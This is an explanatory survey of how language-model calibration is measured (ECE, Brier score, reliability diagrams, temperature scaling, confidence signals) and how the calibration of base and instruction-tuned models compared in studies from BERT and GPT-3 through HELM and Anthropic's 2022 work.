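# Calibration of base and instruction-tuned language models, before and after GPT-4

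## What calibration is and how it is measured in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the probability of each option measures the model's confidence in it. A model that assigns 0.7 to option B is 70% confident that B is correct. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. If only half are, the model is overconfident.

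A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The best-known evidence that training a model to be an assistant changes its calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023, which showed good calibration before that training and much worse calibration after it. How far this result holds for other models depends on what their assistant training consisted of. It also depends, more than it should, on how the researcher measured calibration.

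### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers first pre-train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Given a question, a base model may well write the answer, but it may also write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

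Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. This changes only the training text. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is still the next-token loss used in pre-training, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in its account of a typical recipe.

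Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on human preferences instead of text to imitate. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the steps: people rank several outputs, the developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method of the same name (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Many recent training methods add another round in which a program assigns the reward, for instance by checking whether the final number in a maths problem is correct.

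Researchers tend to call the released assistant an "instruction-tuned model", whichever of these steps its training included. Comparing a base model with its assistant version therefore shows only the combined effect of those steps.

The line between the two phases has also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose whole training pipeline is public. The models go through ordinary pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, into which the developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning come after that. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, and a base model from 2025 is not quite the same kind of model as one from 2020. However, the institute released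 the checkpoints from the end of every stage, so anyone can measure calibration after each one.

### From a definition to a number

Take a set of questions with correct answers *Y*. Let *Ŷ* be the model's answer to a question and *P̂* its confidence in that answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

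A model is calibrated if, among its answers with confidence *p*, a share *p* is right. This share depends on the population of questions, so a model calibrated on one kind, such as trivia, may not be calibrated on another, such as law exams. Nobody can check calibration exactly, because confidence is continuous and a finite test will rarely contain two answers with a confidence of exactly 0.7134. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.

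A reliability diagram plots the bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

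$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 480 are right, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 240 are right. In the first bin, accuracy is 0.8, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1. In the second, accuracy is 0.6, so the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

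An ECE of 0.06 could equally describe an underconfident model, because the ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out. If half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.81 and are all right, while the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 70% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

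### A calibrated model can be useless

The model in the example got 720 of 1,000 questions right. If every answer instead had a confidence of 0.72, all the answers would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.72, and the ECE would fall from 0.06 to zero. The confidences would then be perfectly calibrated, but a user couldn't use them to decide which answers to trust.

The flat confidences have lost discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE does not measure this. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original confidences score about 0.62 and the flat ones exactly 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends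 only on the order of the confidences and stays the same if all of them are halved.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who says 0.5 to every yes-or-no question gets 0.25. In the example, the original model scores 0.198 and the flat one 0.202, so the miscalibrated model does slightly better. A decomposition that meteorologists worked out in the 1970s explains why. The Brier score equals calibration error (in squared form), minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. Resolution is the spread of the bins' accuracies around the average. For the original model, the sum is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016. The flat model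 has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.2016. In their survey of the metrics, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) likewise note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by predicting its average accuracy, while only the true frequencies minimize the Brier score.

Comparing confidence signals by ECE alone can favor the worse one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several signals from small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The confidence that the models stated in words had the lowest ECE, 0.033. Agreement among repeated answers had an ECE of 0.068, but it had double the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated confidences had a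 low ECE because they stayed near the 28% average. After recalibration, they never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is a matter of probabilities that are all too sharp or all too flat, and for that there is a cheap correction. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score for each option, the logit *z*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T* first:

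$$\hat{q}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and a *T* below 1 sharpens it. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to the four options of a question, setting *T* to 2.5 lowers the top probability to about 0.68 and raises the others to about 0.11 each. The same option still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. The "temperature" setting that controls how varied a chatbot's outputs are is the same operation. For calibration, the researcher picks the *T* that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood on a held-out set of questions, then keeps it fixed.

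Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular. They found that modern image classifiers were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% and did better than several methods with many more parameters. But it applies the same temperature to every question, so if a model is overconfident in law and underconfident in arithmetic, it cannot correct both. It also needs the logits, or at least the probabilities, which a user of a commercial chatbot may not have.

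### Four ways to read a model's confidence

An image classifier has one natural confidence. A language model offers at least four, and they ask for different kinds of access.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. For a free-text answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length. But different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them, so a low figure may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. The method also requires the model's weights or an interface that exposes token probabilities, and from 2023 on outside researchers lost much of that access to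 the leading models.

P(True) avoids the wording problem by asking the model a second question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the confidence. This method requires the same access, but it works for answers of any length, including answers the model didn't write.

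Stated confidence can be measured from text alone. The user asks for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident", and the model writes one. This method is popular because it works on any chatbot, but the replies cluster. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher. Base models can be difficult to test this way. The study's only base model, asked to choose among five labels, used almost only "certain" and "no idea", and the planned comparison with its assistant version could not be made.

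Sampled confidence also needs only the model's text output, but it requires many calls. The researcher asks the same question, say, ten times with some randomness switched on, and measures confidence as the share of samples that give the same answer. If the answers are free text, another model usually judges which ones mean the same thing. Researchers use the term semantic calibration for how well the shares of answers grouped this way match accuracy. Ten samples allow only eleven possible confidence values, and an error that the model makes consistently will appear in all ten samples and receive full confidence.

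These four signals of confidence do not reliably agree. Across their tests, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between the models' stated confidence and either the agreement among samples or a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. Stated confidence was also inconsistent across different ways of asking for it. They asked for it as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. The rank correlations between the three versions ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Even when a model had stated a confidence of 90% or more, it passed on about a quarter of the questions. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result is a good reason to distrust any statement that a model "is calibrated" if it doesn't name the signal.

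The gap also appears in ECE. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested models on MMLU, a benchmark used in most studies of this topic, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The base version of Gemma 3 (4B), a small Google model, had an ECE of 0.06 by answer-token probability, 0.02 by P(True) and 0.46 by stated percentage. The study's design accounts for part of the last figure. For stated confidence and P(True), the researchers presented all four options in turn and asked about each, so three proposals in four were wrong, and a model that gives "80%" for every option scores very badly. This is a fair test of confidence in proposed answers, which differs from a model's confidence in the answer it chose itself.

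### Why ECE figures from different papers do not compare

Even with the signal fixed, "ECE on MMLU" is not one quantity. Three studies of base models and assistants, among them Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used these settings for answer-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions:

| Study | Options that count | Bins | Worked examples in the prompt |
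|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | top answer only | 10, equal count | none or five |
| Zhu and colleagues | top answer only | 10, equal width | five |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | all four | 10, equal width | none |

The choice in the second column alone can change the ECE by a factor of two. For example, a model might give its top option 0.9 on every four-option question, split the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three, and be right on 80% of the questions. Counting only the top answer, its ECE is 0.10. Counting all four options, its ECE is 0.05, because three quarters of the entries now have a confidence of 0.033 and are correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of only 0.033. Kadavath and colleagues include all the options in their calibration charts but only the top answer in their ECE. They state this, and add that the top-answer version gives the larger number.

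The choice of bins also affects ECE. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. On a four-option question the top answer always has at least a quarter of the probability, so the lowest bins stay empty, and a strong model's answers nearly all fall in the last one or two. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers. The number of bins matters as well. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model almost always gave values like 90, 95 and 100. A difference of that size can reorder two similar models, but it could not make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated.

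A bigger problem is that measured calibration depends on the prompt. Researchers often put a few solved questions, called "shots", before the real one. Kadavath and colleagues measured better calibration with five shots than with none, and better calibration when the model chose among lettered options than when it wrote out the whole answer.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the surrounding text more cleanly. They took answers that five open instruction-tuned models had given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's token probability after different preceding text. The answer and whether it was marked correct stayed fixed. The average probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the model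 looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and with the original prompt it looked overconfident in all 20. Changing how ECE was estimated had less than a tenth as much effect on their comparison as changing the text.

When Kim and Kang switched from free-text answers to lettered options, the shift in their ECE comparison shrank to 0.057 or less for four of the five models. The shift was also weaker in base models. This is somewhat reassuring, because most of the evidence on base models and assistants comes from lettered multiple-choice questions. But 0.057 is about as large as the total ECE of many base models. The prompts also differ, since a chat assistant normally receives the question inside a template that marks the user's turn and its own, while a base model receives plain text.

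Developers have mostly stopped reporting calibration, and they never settled on a common protocol for measuring it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They name the GPT-4 report as the notable earlier exception. Most figures since the GPT-4 report come from outside groups that each use their own bins and prompts, so an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another may describe identical behaviour. The useful comparisons are those within a single study, where the base model and the assistant went through the same procedure.

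## First measurements, from GPT-3 to HELM, 2020–2022

In 2020 researchers had good reason to expect language models to be overconfident. Three years earlier, Guo and colleagues had found that modern image classifiers were overconfident, and their explanation seemed to apply to any large network. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to 1. This also raises the network's confidence on new examples, but its accuracy on them doesn't rise as much.

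Over the next two years, several groups tested the calibration of language models and reached different conclusions. One group called OpenAI's GPT-3 "uncalibrated" on MMLU. About a year later, another group found that DeepMind's Gopher, also a base model, was calibrated on the same benchmark. Differences in both the models and the tests contributed to the disagreement.

### Encoders such as BERT

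The early tests were on BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders and do not write text. Their developers pre-train them to fill in hidden words in a passage, and users then fine-tune them to classify texts. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned both models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, and commonsense reasoning. Each task had one test set from the same source as the training data and a harder one from a different source.

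On familiar data, both models were calibrated without any correction. On unfamiliar data, they were much better calibrated than ESIM, an older network without pre-training, which was overconfident. Pre-training seemed to reduce the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had described. Training toward softer targets, which treat the correct class as somewhat less than 100% certain, further improved calibration on unfamiliar data.

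In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Chen, Yuan and colleagues tracked calibration during fine-tuning while varying six factors, including the number of training steps, model size and whether the model was pre-trained. As training went on, the models learned the task but not calibration, and their confidence kept rising whether their predictions were right or wrong. Chen and colleagues noted that this was hard to reconcile with two accepted conclusions, that pre-training improves calibration and that larger pre-trained models are better calibrated. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), a 2021 study by Dan and Roth had already cast doubt on the second conclusion by finding that smaller pre-trained models gave more reliable predictions.

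The two positions are easier to reconcile if calibration comes from pre-training and fine-tuning reduces it. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) supports this reading. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa was well calibrated at its original task of filling in hidden words, tested on Wikipedia articles. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights, makes the model forget what it had learned. This closely resembles the later contrast between base models and assistants. However, filling in a hidden word and classifying a sentence are different tasks, so the change of task may explain part of the drop in calibration.

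### GPT-3 and Gopher take the same exam

A generative base model can answer questions without fine-tuning, so researchers could test it directly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and ran GPT-3 on it through OpenAI's API. Each prompt had a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, the new question with its lettered options, and the word "Answer:". The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 43.9% right with five solved questions and about 37.7% with none. The three smaller versions stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

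Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3's calibration by comparing its average confidence in each of the 57 subjects with its accuracy there. With no solved questions in the prompt, confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.63 across subjects, and the largest gap was 24 percentage points. With five solved questions, the correlation rose to 0.81 and the largest gap fell to 14 points. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated and that solved questions helped only somewhat. Some of its confident mistakes were right answers to slightly different questions. For example, when asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, which is the number of pairs rather than the total of 46.

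The 14-point gap is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because it is the largest among 57 subjects. The smallest subjects have only 100 test questions, so their measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a 10-point gap in one of them by chance. The 24-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

A comparison by subject also differs from ECE, which ignores the subject. If a model is 10 points overconfident in mathematics and 10 points underconfident in history, the errors can cancel in the ECE but not in the comparison by subject. If it is overconfident on hard history questions and underconfident on easy ones, the comparison by subject may show no error for history. Hendrycks and colleagues also computed an error over bins of confidence, squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging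 them so that large gaps count for more. This error was 19.4% for elementary mathematics with no solved examples in the prompt, so GPT-3's poor calibration there was not just an artefact of averaging.

DeepMind ran the same kind of analysis on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested it on MMLU with five solved example questions and plotted one point for each subject. They judged the model well calibrated but published only the chart, without an ECE, so it is hard to say how much better calibrated it was than GPT-3.

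Most of the set-up was the same for GPT-3 and Gopher, which both chose among lettered options after seeing five solved questions and had both trained on 300 billion tokens. However, Gopher was larger, had trained on different text, and answered far more questions correctly, with an accuracy of 60.0%. The improvement in calibration is therefore more likely to come from the model than from the test. Still, neither group had set a threshold for calling a model calibrated, and the description of GPT-3 with five solved questions may have been too harsh.

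*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. It tested OpenAI's GPT models and Google's internal models, which ranged from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Calibration and performance both improved with scale but remained poor in absolute terms. Kadavath and colleagues reported a similar trend in Anthropic's base models that summer, with much better calibration in the largest models.

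Larger image classifiers, by contrast, had been worse calibrated than smaller ones. One plausible reason is that classifiers train on labelled examples of the task, often many times over, and can become overconfident about them, whereas base models do not train on the task in this way.

### GPT-3 learns to state its confidence

All these results used token probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) instead tried to get GPT-3 to write down its confidence. They chose arithmetic because the sums that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not succeed by imitating human doubts.

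The researchers built 21 kinds of arithmetic problem and subdivided them by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. They measured how often GPT-3 got each type right and used that share as the training label. If it solved 44% of the problems of some type, every answer of that type was labeled "44%", whether or not the answer was right. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model through OpenAI's API on about 10,000 such examples, all of them addition and subtraction or close relatives such as rounding.

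The tests used other problems. One set consisted mostly of multiplication and division, with a single right answer to each problem. The other had many right answers to each problem, as in "Name any prime number below 208". Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with the token probability of the answer, with a version of P(True) that they had also fine-tuned, and with a constant confidence for every answer. The calibration error here is the average gap over equal-count bins, and all figures are percentages, with lower ones better:

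| Confidence signal | Many right answers: Brier score | Many right answers: calibration error | One right answer: Brier score | One right answer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability, no fine-tuning | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant confidence | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

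Token probability did badly on problems with many right answers, where it was severely underconfident because the right answers had to share the probability. There are dozens of primes below 208, for example. On problems with one right answer, the same unmodified base model had a calibration error of 9.4% and the best Brier score of the four. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of GPT-3's calibration.

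The stated percentages did best on the test where token probability failed, but they did worse than token probability on multiplication and division. In a second set of results in the same paper, their Brier scores are 29.0 and 12.7 instead of 22.0 and 15.5, but they still do better than token probability on the first test and worse on the second.

It is less clear what GPT-3 had learned, since it might simply have picked up that problems with long numbers are hard. To check, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the labels from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, this model's Brier score was clearly worse than that of GPT-3's stated confidence, at 17.7 against 12.7. On the problems with many right answers, the scores were 29.7 and 29.0, so the simple explanation is hard to rule out there from the Brier score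 alone.

Lin and colleagues also gave the model examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its stated confidence was visibly miscalibrated with a few examples, began to improve at about 25, and was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's at 50. Because 50 examples cover very few of the possible problem types, the researchers suspected that GPT-3 already had some internal representation of how likely it was to be right, and that the examples only showed it what to report. They made the task slightly easier in this experiment by averaging the model's five most probable replies instead of using the one it would have written.

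Teaching GPT-3 to express confidence in everyday phrases proved harder than teaching it to use percentages. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers taught GPT-3 to add hedges such as "I think" when its top token probability was low. Its answers were right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without one, so the hedges were somewhat informative. When they taught it to add expressions of certainty instead, accuracy was 79% with or without them.

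Lin and colleagues' experiment matters for the later debate because it shows that post-training does not have to damage calibration. But they trained for calibration directly, which the developers of assistants generally did not do.

### Thirty models through one harness

By 2022, the results came from so many different prompts and metrics that nobody could rank the models. Stanford University's HELM benchmark was meant to fix this. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organizations on the same tasks, usually with five solved examples in the prompt. They measured calibration on 14 of their 16 core tasks, computing ECE over ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

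"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) found no general relationship between accuracy and calibration. The results differed even between two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On OpenBookQA, which asks science questions, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. BIG-bench's finding that calibration improves with scale evidently describes an average over many tasks, and individual tasks can show the opposite.

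A single model's calibration varied just as much between tasks. A 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere had an ECE of 0.06 on questions about stories and 0.341 on HellaSwag. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag were that model and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had an ECE of 0.286 there.

Text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and the Cohere model was not. Their accuracy on HellaSwag was almost the same (81.5% and 81.1%), but text-davinci-002 had the lower calibration error. The GPT-4 report would make the opposite pattern famous a few months later. The comparison is very weak evidence, since the models came from different companies and OpenAI had not disclosed how it built text-davinci-002.

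HELM also included Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant, trained with RLHF, and three smaller instruction-tuned models from OpenAI. In their main findings, Liang and colleagues credited instruction tuning with better accuracy, robustness and fairness, but they discussed calibration only in relation to the task and the prompt. The effect of assistant training on calibration was not yet a prominent question.

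HELM also measured discrimination, by checking each model's accuracy on the questions where its confidence was highest. Many models were more confident on easier questions than on harder ones, even when their probabilities didn't match their accuracy.

### Why the verdicts differed

Measured calibration can change more with the questions than with the model. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) measured GPT-3's ECE by token probability on three sets of questions, counting an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. By then OpenAI sold both base and instruction-tuned models under the GPT-3 name, so these figures may not describe the model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Within the study, though, ECE rose as accuracy fell, from 3.8% on the set where GPT-3 got 73.8% right to 18.9% where it got 40.5% right and 25.0% where it got 29.8% right. The contrast between GPT-3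 and Gopher on MMLU fits this pattern, but HellaSwag is an exception.

Measuring confidence by the agreement among repeated answers, instead of by token probability, lowered ECE from 18.9% to 14.3% on one set and from 25.0% to 20.7% on another. But it raised ECE from 3.8% to 11.9% on the set that GPT-3 answered best.

Solved examples in the prompt had improved GPT-3's calibration on MMLU, but beyond the first few the benefit is hard to see. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* varied their number on one set of questions:

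| Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 38.8 | 24.4 | 25.5 |
| 16 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 23.3 |
| 64 | 42.8 | 13.4 | 22.1 |

Accuracy rose steadily, while ECE nearly doubled between four and eight examples and then fell. This is most likely because the first example or two show the model what kind of answer to give, and later ones add little except noise. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy, which improved clearly from no examples to one on nearly every task and inconsistently after that. The choice of examples can matter more than their number. On one reading task, GPT-3's base model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 out of 1 with three different random selections of examples.

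Answer format may be the most important difference when comparing base models with assistants. A researcher can list all the options with letters and ask for a letter, as on MMLU, or score the text of each option separately. Liang and colleagues tried both methods on six models. On HellaSwag, OPT, a 175-billion-parameter base model from Meta, got 79.1% right with separate scoring and 30.2% with lettered options. Separate scoring also gave all six models a lower calibration error on HellaSwag.

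On OpenBookQA, OPT got 30.9% of questions right when it had to answer with a letter, while Anthropic's assistant got 69.6%. When Liang and colleagues scored each option separately, the two models were within three points of each other. OPT could evidently identify many of the correct answers but could not match them to their letters, so its confidence in a letter is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is about the answers themselves. Lettered tests of 2022 base models partly measured whether the models could handle the format, which gave an advantage to an assistant trained to follow instructions. Gopher could handle the format, and the largest GPT-3 could too, though less reliably.

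### Who could check

Outside researchers could repeat the work on GPT-3. OpenAI did not release its weights, but the API returned token probabilities and allowed fine-tuning. The studies by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues depended on the API. BERT and RoBERTa were free to download. Gopher was available only inside DeepMind, and the Google models in the BIG-bench study were available only inside Google.

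Of HELM's 30 models, ten had public weights, 17 were available through a commercial API, and three were closed models whose owners gave the project access: Anthropic's assistant and two models from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Liang and colleagues could not get access to Gopher or Google's PaLM. Five of the ten open models did not supply the probabilities HELM needed, and AI21 Labs' API returned incorrect ones.

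GPT-3, which any paying customer could test, had the least favourable calibration results of the period. Gopher and Anthropic's base models looked better calibrated, but in 2022 only their developers could test them, so nobody else could check whether the results held with different questions or a different prompt. This doesn't mean the developers were wrong, since their models were also newer and mostly more capable.

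## Anthropic's 2022 study of its own base models

Anthropic's favourable results came from the period's most detailed study of base-model calibration, which Kadavath and colleagues posted in July 2022 and revised that November. Their long-term aim was to train honest AI systems, and a system can report its confidence honestly only if it can assess its own knowledge. They first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions, then had the models judge their own free-text answers, and finally trained them to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly.

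The study used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had pre-trained each on 850 billion tokens. The multiple-choice questions came from BIG-bench, MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions), QuALITY (which asks about long passages) and LogiQA (which requires logical reasoning).

### One letter for each option

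Each prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". DeepMind had used a similar format for Gopher, and its promising result on MMLU led Kadavath and colleagues to experiment with formats.

The lettered format helps in two ways. The prompt lists every option, so the model only has to divide its probability among those answers instead of among all the ways of wording an answer. Each option also corresponds to a single token, so there is no need to combine the probabilities of several tokens or correct for the length of the answer. Listing the options is not enough on its own, since calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists them but has the model write out the whole answer.

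When the answer options were labelled with letters, the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities were close to its accuracy on BIG-bench as a whole. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five solved questions. The largest model was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA and LogiQA, even though LogiQA was difficult for language models. A model that often fails can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over several options.

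Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for every BIG-bench task and found no noticeable correlation, even though larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Calibration was fairly bad on some tasks with many questions, which the average over BIG-bench hides. A few months later, HELM reported similarly mixed results for models from many developers.

The choice of solved questions probably made calibration look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers drew them at random from the test itself, and for BIG-bench from the same subtask, so the model saw several examples of exactly the kind of question it was about to answer. A user with a new question can't usually supply such examples. But calibration was typically good even without solved questions, so this choice cannot explain the main finding.

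Anthropic soon relied on this calibration in its own training. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes using a language model instead of a person to judge which of two responses is less harmful. Anthropic showed a base model both responses as options (A) and (B) and used the probabilities of the letters as training labels. These labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. Anthropic also tried an RLHF-trained model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This model usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and no longer calibrated. Clamping them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

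### "None of the above"

A model can choose among listed options by comparing them, without determining whether any of them is correct. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, this made the new option correct exactly when the original option D had been correct.

Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option D became much worse. Even the largest model gave "none of the above" too little probability. Including five or 20 solved questions in the prompt did not correct this bias.

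Some of the drop may come from questions that don't suit the replacement. The researchers thought it was sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) were stricter in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. One of their examples asks what an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind is called. If "none of the above" replaces the right answer, "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They had GPT-4o screen the questions for such problems, and it accepted on average 73% of the questions in science and technical subjects but only 50% in the social sciences.

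The effect persisted after this screening. Tam and colleagues tested 28 newer models on the remaining questions and found that accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was correct. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Accuracy stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option. They also measured token probabilities for one model, GPT-4o mini, whose confidence in its chosen option fell by only about 0.03 on average. A model can therefore be calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions and still be badly overconfident when the right answer is missing.

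### Judging an answer as true or false

Kadavath and colleagues first tested P(True) on answers written by people. For each BIG-bench question, they took the correct option and one random wrong option and asked the model separately whether each was correct. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near 0 and 1. These extremes matter most in practice because users are most likely to act on an answer without checking it when the model's confidence is very high.

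In a harder test, the model judged its own answers. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and then asked the model whether a given answer was true. The tasks were answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), supplying the missing last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), doing arithmetic, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval).

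Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. One likely reason is that a model had already assigned a fairly high probability to the mistakes it wrote. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. The base model also has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text in its prompt.

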